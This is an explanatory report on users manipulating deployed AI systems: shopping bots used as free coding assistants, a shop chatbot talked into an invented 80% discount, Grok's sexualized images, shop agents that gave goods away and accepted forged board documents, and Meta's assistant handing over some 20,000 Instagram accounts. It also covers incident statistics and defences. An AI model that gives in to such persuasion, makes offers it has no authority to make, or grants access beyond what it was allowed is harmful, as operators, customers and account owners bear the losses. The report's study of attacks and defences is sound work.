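Users of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, used up Amazon's computing power on tasks unrelated to shopping. In late 2025 Reddit users worked out that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude model and that a simple keyword filter was meant to limit it to shopping. Fast Company reports that some users claimed to have got past the filter and used Rufus as a free general assistant. In spring 2026 CIO confirmed the weakness by getting Rufus to do a small coding task and provide a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Researchers also found that Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to get dangerous chemicals.

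Amazon has not published what this cost. Kale estimates that an ordinary question to a customer service bot uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding question more than 2,000, roughly ten times as many. If 5% of conversations cost ten times the normal amount, then for every 100 conversations the company pays for

95 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 145

units instead of 100. Its bill rises by 45%, and the freeloaders account for about a third of it. But the 5% is a guess that Kale uses as an illustration, not a measurement. Justin St-Maurice, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, doubts that many people bother, since ChatGPT has a free version. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner adds that most large companies have flat-rate contracts or run their own models, so a few extra coding questions would hardly affect their costs.

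The costs could grow if criminals resell the access. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes businesses that sell fraudulently obtained AI services at about a tenth of the normal price. Most of the methods it lists involve free trial credits, unpaid bills and stolen cards, but it also mentions hijacked support chatbots. A program that sends other people's questions through a shop's bot all day would use far more tokens than someone who wants help with homework.

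### An 80% discount

In February 2026 a British shop owner asked for legal advice on Reddit because a customer wanted him to honour a discount that the shop's chatbot had offered. According to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the chatbot answered questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., when the owner was away, and had worked well for more than six months. Then the customer spent an hour talking to it. He got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts on an imaginary order and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot invented a code for 25% off and eventually raised the discount to 80%.

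The checkout rejected the code because it did not exist. The customer still placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to sue. The 80% discount would have cost the shop more than £6,400. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so his known losses were time and worry. This account comes from one anonymous post, although the details are plausible and the owner had no obvious reason to invent them.

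No court seems to have ruled on the dollar car or the discount. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that businesses should answer for their chatbots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a company when its own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that its agent can make a deal. She cites a Canadian tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

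The cases differ in whether the customer could reasonably rely on what the chatbot said. The Air Canada passenger asked an honest question and relied on the answer. The British customer spent an hour getting the chatbot to make an offer, which the checkout then refused, and Bakke dictated his own terms, so neither could easily claim to have been misled. Holding companies to anything users can extract from a chatbot would reward manipulation, but letting companies disown every chatbot statement would have left the Air Canada passenger to pay for the airline's mistake. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's behaviour made the British case easier to resolve.

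### Burger bots that write code

In spring 2026, viral posts claimed that McDonald's customer service bot could debug Python code and told people to stop paying for AI subscriptions. All of the Instagram posts used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent. This denial is anonymous, but nobody seems to have produced better evidence for the claim than the image. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), a post on an AI security company's website, nevertheless presents the failure as fact.

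Chipotle's bot, Pepper, is a harder case because the accounts contradict each other.

- **March:** Nishant Hooda, chief executive of a company called Docket, posted an image on LinkedIn of Pepper answering a coding question. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated it as genuine and said that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. The same article lists Docket among the companies that help businesses test such bots.
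- **April:** Chipotle's spokeswoman Sally Evans told CIO that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper did use.
- **June:** Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that a developer, Maksim Soltan, had worked out how to send requests straight to Pepper's servers. Rob Dezendorf, who describes himself as a creative technologist, then connected them to a coding program and called the result ChipotlAI Max. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle quickly changed its product to block this.

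Soltan and Dezendorf published their software, but it is unclear whether Pepper ever wrote code with it. Gizmodo treats the coding as real but does not describe testing it, and Dezendorf presented the project partly as a prank. If Chipotle did block the connection, Pepper's servers were probably open to outside programs, but a company might block such access even if the bot could only take food orders.

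Evans's denial doesn't settle the matter either. She called one image a fake, but Pepper could still have given genuine answers on other occasions. Her broader claim that Pepper has no generative AI would rule those out, at least for that time, but Chipotle offered no evidence for it. The claim does fit Gizmodo's description of Pepper as a 2020 product built on Amelia, an older conversation program that would probably need an added language model to write Python. An independent recording of a request and its answer, made before Chipotle's change, would have resolved this. Without one, neither the McDonald's nor the Chipotle story should count as a confirmed jailbreak.

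Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo doubted that using a public chatbot for coding counts as computer hacking. Joseph DeMarco compared it to taking too many free samples at a supermarket. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, saw more risk in Dezendorf's instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots, which could help prove intent. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that it was "definitely not legal".

### What the defences cost honest customers

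Schneier and Raghavan recommend training a food-ordering bot narrowly on the language of orders and having it send everything else to a manager. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, suggests small models for particular subjects, which a company can run on its own computers, though she calls this the most expensive option. A model that was not trained on Python is of little use to someone looking for a free coding assistant. But it also can't help customers with sensible questions its designers did not expect, unless a person is available to take over. Pranks within a narrow bot's subject may still disrupt it. Schneier and Raghavan mention a story that a Taco Bell ordering system crashed when someone asked for 18,000 cups of water.

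Filters check the user's message, the bot's reply or both. A filter can be a list of words or a second language model, though a second model adds cost and may slow down the answer. In 2025 a chatbot at Virgin Money, a British bank, told off a customer for using the word "virgin", according to Fortune's *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer* (2025). Even an accurate filter can block more honest users than hostile ones. If one conversation in 100 is hostile, a filter that blocks 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block 90 hostile conversations and 198 honest ones in every 10,000.

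Companies can also limit the length of answers or conversations, as Microsoft did with Bing. Users can get around a limit on answers by splitting a task into pieces, while a customer with one complicated problem may not get a full answer. Banning people who behave oddly can also shut out ordinary customers. Fullpath introduced automatic bans after the Chevrolet episode, and a Gizmodo reporter who chatted to another dealer's bot about Harry Potter and got it to write a poem soon lost access to it (Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar*). He was testing the bot, but a bored customer might have typed much the same.

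The most reliable protection against false offers is to keep prices and discount codes in ordinary software that the bot cannot change. That protected the British shop, whose checkout rejected the invented code. The bot could still claim to be giving a discount, though, and an honest customer might believe it. Fullpath puts a disclaimer on every chat telling people to check all information with the dealership, which leaves customers to do the work the bot was supposed to save them. A bot without authority to grant refunds or exceptions also has to pass those requests to a person, which DPD's bot could not do for Beauchamp. Some companies avoid the delay by letting an assistant change accounts or move money itself, but a user who manipulates such an assistant can then get it to make those changes or payments.

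## Image generators and AI agents turned by their users

When users manipulate a chatbot that can only write text, they mostly embarrass the company that runs it. From 2024, users who manipulated AI systems could also spread fake sexual pictures of strangers, made with image generators, or take over strangers' accounts. The account takeovers involved an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, for instance by changing a customer's records or sending a payment.

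### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members shared advice on using Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Designer blocked requests that contained Swift's name, but it accepted altered spellings and descriptions of sexual scenes that avoided sexual words.

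Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the pictures and had found no evidence that anyone got past its filters for explicit content. It still tightened its checks on the wording of requests, and 404 Media then reported that the group's methods had stopped working. X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. Neither measure affected copies people had already saved. Nobody published a count of the pictures.

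### Grok's pictures, counted

At the end of 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly from its own account. Many people asked it to undress women, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Some did the same with pictures of children. Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

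Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. There are two main estimates of how many were sexual.

- The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images. One model picked out images containing women and the other judged whether those were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They arrived at 41%, or about 1.8 million images of women, and called this conservative.
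- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million.

With samples this large, chance explains almost none of the gap. CCDH also counted men and children, covered two more days, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate for children, about 23,000, is much less precise because it is scaled up from only 101 images. A random sample that size could easily be off by a fifth either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

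Neither count measures consent, since some people may have asked for pictures of themselves and some of the women shown may not be real. Both counts exclude anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

The practice had started before Musk's post. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics, a research group, looked at 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". If that share held for the nine days before the surge, Grok had already posted about 165,000 such pictures. X did not restrict the tool until 8 January.

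### What X changed

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to users who pay for certain features, which sharply cut the number of images. The following week X said that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing anymore. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

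Removing the images Grok had already posted was slower. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January. Anyone with the direct link could also still access some images that X had removed.

### Regulators and courts

Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works against online sexual abuse, won Europe's first binding court order against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent. It sued after deciding that regulators were too slow, according to Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). At a hearing in March, Grok's developer, xAI, argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalized for what malicious users did. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing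 images* (2026) reports that a courtroom demonstration on 9 March showed Grok still undressing people without their consent, two months after xAI had tightened its safeguards.

On 26 March the Amsterdam court banned Grok from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while users could still exploit it this way. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the penalty as €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban effectively applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live.

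In June Canada's privacy commissioner found that xAI and X had broken federal privacy law. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that he recommended suspending the tool until proper safeguards were in place. xAI accepted only some of his recommendations. He cannot fine companies under that law, and his office used the case to ask for that power.

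Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content. By then it had gathered "an extensive amount of information" but had not reached a finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

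The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December 2026. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

An EU ban on AI "nudifier" tools took effect that same week. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes it as covering sexually explicit images of identifiable people who have not consented. Many of the images Grok produced in January showed people in swimwear, and probably not all of these count as explicit.

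### Can a system that simply complies be steered?

Most of Grok's users only had to ask, while the people who made the Swift pictures had to get around a barrier. If a tool does what its developer intended, using it to humiliate someone is third-party misuse, and the tool has not failed in the sense used here. Whether Grok failed therefore depends on what xAI wanted it to do at the time.

There is little sign that xAI objected to pictures of adults made before the January restrictions. Its owner had advertised the feature by using it on himself. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, and she argues that the company had removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. X's head of product boasted of record engagement during the surge without mentioning the images. Blaming these pictures on hostile users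 would understate the company's responsibility.

The people who asked Grok for sexual images of children, by contrast, did turn it against its operator's stated purpose, since X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and producing such images is a crime in many countries. The same is true of anyone who got Grok to undress a real adult after X had said it no longer allowed this. Neither group needed much skill, which reflects badly on the operator, but the users still acted deliberately.

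Samra, a Canadian lawyer, reads the privacy commissioner's decision to mean that companies are accountable for foreseeable misuse of their systems, whether or not they intended it.

### Praise for Hitler, July 2025

The operator's role in a failure was also disputed when Grok praised Hitler on X on 8 July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode began with questions about an account that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok made an antisemitic remark about the account holder's surname, and other users prompted worse remarks with leading questions. xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

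Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. As a result, xAI said, users' posts shaped Grok's answers even when those posts were extremist. xAI removed the instructions.

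According to xAI, the company had told Grok to be compliant, although Musk's remark makes compliance sound like a weakness that users found in the model. A week earlier, the same people were on X with the same opinions, and Grok had not called itself MechaHitler. The instructions had changed, so most of the blame belongs to xAI. Users who saw what was happening and pushed for more are responsible for some of the worst posts and probably for how many there were, but those who asked ordinary questions and got antisemitic answers did not steer Grok.

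This division relies on xAI's description of its own mistake, which outsiders can only partly check. xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions, which had recently included a line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI deleted that line on 8 July as well.

### An agent behind the counter

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested what happens when customers bargain with an AI agent. In spring 2025, it and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and talked to customers over the company's messaging system.

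Anthropic staff talked the AI agent running the shop into giving them discount codes and lowering prices after a sale. It also gave some items away. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made no sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it said it would stop offering one, but it resumed within days. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Persuasion was only part of the reason, since its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below cost. Strictly speaking, these customers also don't count as hostile users, because they worked for the operator.

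In late 2025 Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and Joanna Stern described the result that December. One reporter talked the agent into a period of free goods by appealing to its supposed politics. Another got the price set to zero by claiming that charging broke a company rule. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, and gave it away. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. A reporter forged board documents suspending the chief executive's authority, and both agents accepted them. The experiment lost hundreds of dollars. Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the agent, so this was closer to red teaming than to theft.

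Anthropic had better results in its own offices, where it reported that the artificial chief executive cut discounts by about 80% and halved giveaways. But the chief executive also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. This is unsurprising, because it was another Claude model and open to the same appeals. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the supervisor did. A price floor in the till's own software would also have worked against the forged documents, since that software doesn't process documents.

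### Twenty thousand Instagram accounts

In June 2026 the press reported that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. The assistant was meant to help people who were locked out of their accounts. An attacker made their connection appear to come from near the victim's home, told the assistant which account they wanted and gave it a new email address to link. The assistant sent a code to that address. The attacker gave the assistant the code and got a button to reset the password (Schneier 2026, *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*).

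An emailed code is a sound test of identity only if it goes to an address the owner registered earlier. Here the code went to the attacker's own address, so it did not show that the attacker owned the account. The assistant controlled the whole recovery process, and nothing outside the conversation checked that the person asking was the owner. The method did not work on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

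Meta told the attorney general of Maine that it was notifying at least 20,225 people, 30 of them in that state. Attackers may not have entered all of their accounts, since SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* calls the accounts potentially affected. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) dates the attacks from 17 April to 31 May. The reported victims include the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Attackers could read private messages and contact details, though Meta says it does not know what they looked at. They also wanted the account names. Krebs (2026) reports a claim that the short names among those stolen could sell for more than half a million dollars in total.

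Meta turned the tool off, cancelled unused reset links and made affected users set new passwords. It promised to fix the check on email addresses before turning the tool back on, and to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms.

Meta said that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code had failed to compare the new address with the one on file (this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). Schneier expects Meta to block this trick but says that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, doubts that the attack counts as prompt injection, because the attackers simply asked the model for what they wanted.

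Meta's account suggests a way around Schneier's objection. If ordinary code had rejected every unregistered email address, the number of ways to persuade the chatbot would not have mattered. But that rule would shut out the people the assistant was meant to help, including anyone who has lost their old email account. They need some other proof of ownership that does not pass through the conversation, such as a device they have used before. A waiting period with a warning to the old address would also give the real owner time to object.

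### Money moved by a post

Someone also got Grok to trigger a cryptocurrency transfer. Bankr is a program that carries out such transfers when it reads an instruction in a post on X. Grok wrote one in a public reply, and Bankr sent tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok's account.

Grok could move money only because Bankr treated whatever it posted as an order from the wallet's owner, although any stranger can influence what Grok posts. Training Grok to spot requests for such posts would help only until someone disguised one in a new way. Bankr could block this route permanently by refusing orders from chatbots' accounts.

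### Limiting powers or training models to resist

An attacker who makes n attempts, each with a probability p of success and a gain of L, can expect to gain

n × p × L

Training a model to resist persuasion lowers the chance that each manipulative request succeeds. Suppose a refund assistant gives in to one such request in ten, at £100 a time. A thousand attempts would cost the company £10,000. Training that cuts the rate to one in a hundred reduces this to £1,000, but an attacker who automates the requests can make ten times as many and bring the loss back to £10,000. A rule in the payment software that no customer can receive more than £20 without staff approval caps the loss at £20 per customer, however persuasive they are. The attacker would then open many accounts, so the rule works only if accounts are hard to create.

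The best experimental evidence on limits comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, most of which had no attacker, and paired each rebuild with a control that lacked only the cause the report had blamed. Agents made the same mistake in 18% to 33% of the rebuilds' runs, depending on which of five current models they used, and in no more than 1% of control runs. The team then tested defences taken from the incident reports. None of the models caused harm when the user had to confirm an action, or when software tracked where the data behind it had come from. Checks for particular wording in an action were weaker, because some rephrased attacks got through.

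Asking the user to confirm an action works when the user is honest and the danger comes from elsewhere, such as a planted document or the agent's own mistake. At Meta the user was the attacker and would have confirmed everything. The confirmation has to come from whoever could be harmed, in that case the account's owner. Wang and colleagues also found that a warning naming the specific danger lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for one of them. Such a warning helps an agent that has overlooked something, but an agent that accepts forged board documents might also accept an argument that the warning does not apply.

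Limits are harder to apply when the harm lies in the output itself. A shop can stop a promised discount at the till, but no separate system sits between a generated picture and its effect. The nearest equivalent is to control what the generator will work on. The Dutch ruling suggests this approach, since the court objected that Grok undressed people without establishing that they had consented. X could let people edit only photos of themselves, after checking that the face matched. That would stop most of the abuse, but also many harmless edits of family pictures. X would still need a trained model or a filter for pictures created from a written description, which is how the Swift images were made.

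Limits are still needed when a person replaces the agent, since call centre staff also fall for impostors. A bank can let a clerk move £500 and require a manager to approve anything larger without assuming that its clerks are gullible. But a clerk who has handed over several accounts in one morning may become suspicious of the callers, whereas Meta's assistant kept granting requests for more than six weeks.

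## The share of recorded incidents that hostile users cause

News coverage of cases like the Instagram takeovers is a poor guide to how many AI failures hostile users cause. Several groups have sorted recorded incidents by cause, and some attribute more than half to people who meant harm. Most of those people were using AI tools that worked normally, often to run scams. Cases where someone steered a system against its operator made up only 1% to 4% of one recent batch of incidents.

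### Who keeps the records

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors combine reports of the same event into one numbered incident. The numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular post by one of the editors (Atherton, 2026). The editors also add older events when they find them, so a rise in new entries doesn't necessarily mean that more incidents happened in that period.

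Booth (2026) notes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the database groups self-driving cars, chatbots and face recognition together without a comprehensive structure. Outside researchers have therefore added their own labels, and most published figures on the causes of AI incidents reflect how someone labelled this one collection.

The OECD (2025) runs a much larger monitor, with about 17,000 entries that software gathers from news articles. It includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. One entry is a study in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand. A hundred attacks would be 6% of the AI Incident Database but only 0.6% of the OECD's list, although the longer list presumably contains more attacks.

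### Why MIT finds that half of incidents are intentional

For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, and his colleagues use a language model to read the reports on each incident and label its cause and type of risk. An earlier edition classed 51% of incidents as intentional, and the current edition still classes about half that way. In the earlier edition, "malicious actors" was the largest category, with 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025.

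Intentional harm can occur without a hostile user. For example, a company may rig its own search results, or a scammer may commit third-party misuse by putting a famous doctor's face on an advertisement for a miracle cream.

Of the 426 incidents classified under malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. If the 426 are 35% of all recorded incidents, the total is about 1,217, and the other 97 are about 8% of it.

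Hostile users could be responsible for more than 8% of incidents, because many failures they cause belong in other categories. A classifier could reasonably put Tay's tweets under toxic content and a chatbot's invented discount under system failures. Some of the 329 frauds may also have begun with a jailbreak, since criminals do coax chatbots into writing phishing emails. The share could also be lower than 8%, because the remaining 97 probably include disinformation campaigns that used ordinary tools.

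If only 10 of the 97 and 2% of the 791 incidents outside the malicious category were user-triggered failures, there would be 26 such failures, or 2% of the total. If it was 60 of the 97 and 10% of the others, there would be 139, or 11%. We can't tell from the published figures which estimate is closer.

Booth reports that malicious incidents have increased eightfold since 2022, mainly because of scams and disinformation. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. These figures are good evidence that fakes have become cheap and common, but we can learn little from them about whether more people are manipulating chatbots or trading programs.

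The labels are also uncertain. The MIT team says its classifier agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but Booth reported in January 2026 that the classifier had not yet been fully validated. Press reports that a chatbot insulted someone often omit whether the user was trying to provoke it, but the classifier still assigns a label.

### A different picture from the same database

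Hoffmann recorded every mechanism that contributed to each incident in a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output, contributed to 89. In another group of 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary tool or used one built to cause harm. She concluded that most incidents were unintentional.

This finding could be very close to MIT's figure of 51%, although the two seem to contradict each other. In a random sample of 200 from a collection in which 51% of incidents are intentional, between 44% and 58% will usually be intentional. Hoffmann also treated borderline cases as unintentional, which would make her share of intentional incidents lower than MIT's.

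Hoffmann's share of failures (89, or 45%) is higher than the 22% that MIT put under system safety and failures, mostly because the two use different categories. She counts a biased algorithm as an AI failure, while MIT has separate categories for discrimination and misinformation. MIT's 22% therefore doesn't include every incident in which an AI system made a mistake.

Hoffmann also found that most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that harmed nobody, so counting every recorded attack as a harmful incident overstates the damage, even if the database contains few attacks overall. The attacks outside the laboratory were often jailbreaks.

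Hernan Huwyler, a professor of risk management, reported the highest share in his *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. He classified 133 incidents from the database between May and November 2025 and put 81 of them, or 61%, under "misuse". That category mixes manipulated chatbots with deepfakes and employees' unapproved use of AI tools, and he gives no separate figures, so we can't extract a share for hostile users. Another 36 incidents were unreliable outputs such as invented facts. In his methods section, he writes that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, which contradicts his results.

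### A rule for coding cases

None of these labels records whether someone turned a system against its operator. Anyone can determine this by applying the following rule to a written account of the incident.

1. **Check the evidence.** If nothing supports the story except an image that anyone could have faked, set the case aside.
2. **Apply the definition.** Ask whether an outsider deliberately steered the system against its operator. If not, the case is an ordinary error, third-party misuse or the operator's own choice.
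3. **Look for harm.** If a real party suffered harm without having agreed to a test, the case is realized harm. Otherwise it is a demonstration or a prank.

The table applies the rule to eight incidents from earlier sections.

| Incident | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Tay's offensive tweets | User-triggered, realized harm | Users got Microsoft's bot to insult real people |
| Cuts to home care in Arkansas | Ordinary error | Beneficiaries answered the questionnaire honestly |
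| The $25 million video call | Third-party misuse | The video tool worked normally |
| The Technion's false traffic jam | User-triggered, demonstration | The researchers chose a campus road to avoid harming drivers |
| Michael Coscia's false copper orders | User-triggered, realized harm | Trading firms lost money |
| McDonald's bot debugging code | Set aside | Every post used the same image as proof |
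| Grok's sexualized pictures of adults before 8 January 2026 | Doubtful | There is little sign that xAI objected at the time |
| Instagram takeovers through Meta's assistant | User-triggered, realized harm | Attackers got into other people's accounts |

Without the McDonald's story, seven cases remain. Three of them (43%) are user-triggered failures with realized harm. Including the false traffic jam raises the share to 57%, and including Grok's pictures raises it to 71%. Counting every case in which somebody acted deliberately against another party's interests adds the video call and raises the share to 86%. These eight cases illustrate the rule and are not a random sample, so the percentages don't indicate how common such failures are. But changing only the definition moves the share of the same seven cases from 43% to 86%.

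Atherton grouped the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. The largest group was 22 scams that used fake or altered media. Another 16 incidents involved political misinformation, 11 involved sexual images or harassment, and five involved cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. These 54 incidents are almost exactly half of the total, which is consistent with MIT's figure for intentional harm.

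The five cyber cases are the most likely to include user-triggered failures, but only one of them clearly qualifies. Someone reportedly jailbroke Claude to help steal sensitive data from the Mexican government. Two more are arguable:

- **Malicious add-ons:** Criminals put add-ons for an AI agent called OpenClaw on a public marketplace, and these stole users' passwords. Whether this counts depends on whether the agent followed planted instructions or simply ran malware that the user had installed.
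- **Copying Claude:** Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Claude gave its usual answers, but Anthropic would not knowingly have given them to those customers.

The other two were misuse, in which a spammer used OpenAI's software to write messages, and ordinary hacking, in which a security company's AI agent broke into a database belonging to the consultancy McKinsey.

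Outside the cyber group, users prompted Grok to sexualize pictures of Renée Good after her killing in Minneapolis. The incident is dated 7 January, a day before X restricted the tool, so it is as doubtful as the Grok case in the table. The one clear case is about 1% of the 109 incidents, and adding the three doubtful ones raises the share to almost 4%. A closer reading of all 109 could add a few more, but it would have to add around 50 to bring the share near the figures for intentional harm.

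### Attacks in demonstrations and accidents in the field

Two catalogues of incidents involving AI agents separate harm that happened from weaknesses that researchers demonstrated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events made public between 2022 and September 2026. Its sources are security advisories, company disclosures, court records, the press and existing incident databases. One person labelled the records and another checked every label. The registry excludes deepfakes, jailbreaks that only produce text, and older applicant-ranking software, so most of the gaming described in this reference would not qualify.

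| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Well over half the records, 285 of them, are weaknesses that somebody found and reported or demonstrated, and only five of those involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that sells security products for agents. Their finding that so few weaknesses led to harm doesn't help sell those products, which makes it easier to believe.

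Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, catalogued 199 incidents. Of the 72 that caused harm in the wild, 62 had no attacker, whereas 88 of the 89 that researchers demonstrated on real products had one. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the demonstrations but only two of the cases in the wild.

The catalogues differ on the share of real harm that attackers cause. Attacks in the wild made up half of the registry's 184 cases of realized harm, compared with 10 of 72 (14%) in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

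- Wang and colleagues put 10 attack campaigns described by security companies in a separate group. Adding them would raise the attackers' share to 20 of 82, or 24%.
- They exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, while the registry includes misuse among its possible triggers. Someone who runs an agent to break into other people's computers can therefore appear in the registry but not in their catalogue.
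- They require that an action the agent chose caused the harm. The registry also includes cases where the AI system was the target, or where a person acted on what it said.

The last difference matters less than one might expect. When Kumar and colleagues count only generative systems in which the agent itself acted, attacks in the wild still make up more than half of the cases with realized harm (44 of 81). The treatment of malicious owners probably explains much of the remaining gap. These owners' misuse of their own agents is usually third-party misuse, so the lower figure is closer to the share that hostile users cause.

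Wang and colleagues used two language models to label incidents and a third to settle disagreements. When the third model relabeled the 72 cases without seeing the earlier labels, its labels for whether there had been an attacker matched in 66. Even if the other six all involved attackers, the total would be only 16 of 72, or 22%. Very few attackers talked an agent into anything. Persuasion in conversation, by a person or another agent, was the main cause of only one of the 199 incidents, while instructions in material the agent had read were the main cause of 82.

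The difference between the laboratory and the field largely reflects what researchers look for. A security researcher sets out to attack a product, so a demonstration almost always has an attacker. It is harder to plan a demonstration in which an agent deletes the wrong database during routine work, and a user who loses data that way usually complains online rather than publishing a paper. Safety tests have the same gap. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that all of them involve planted instructions. An agent could pass every test and still delete a customer's files because it misunderstood a request.

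Research on attacks is still useful. Vendors can fix a weakness after a researcher reports it, and some demonstrated attacks may have caused no harm because researchers found them before criminals did. Attacks can also be harder to notice than accidents. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks, 44 leaked data, and someone whose data has leaked may never find out. Of the 72 harmful incidents in the wild, 32 involved lost data, which the owner tends to notice quickly. The true share of attacks is therefore probably higher than 14%, though nobody knows by how much.

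In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, the share of incidents involving an attacker fell from 79% in 2025 to 43% in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. More people now give agents access to their files and accounts, so more accidents are to be expected. Journalists may also have become more interested in them.

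A few prolific publishers can change these figures a lot. One independent security site supplied 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative agent acted. Excluding that site's records raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding those of the ten largest publishers raises it to 40%.

### What the records miss

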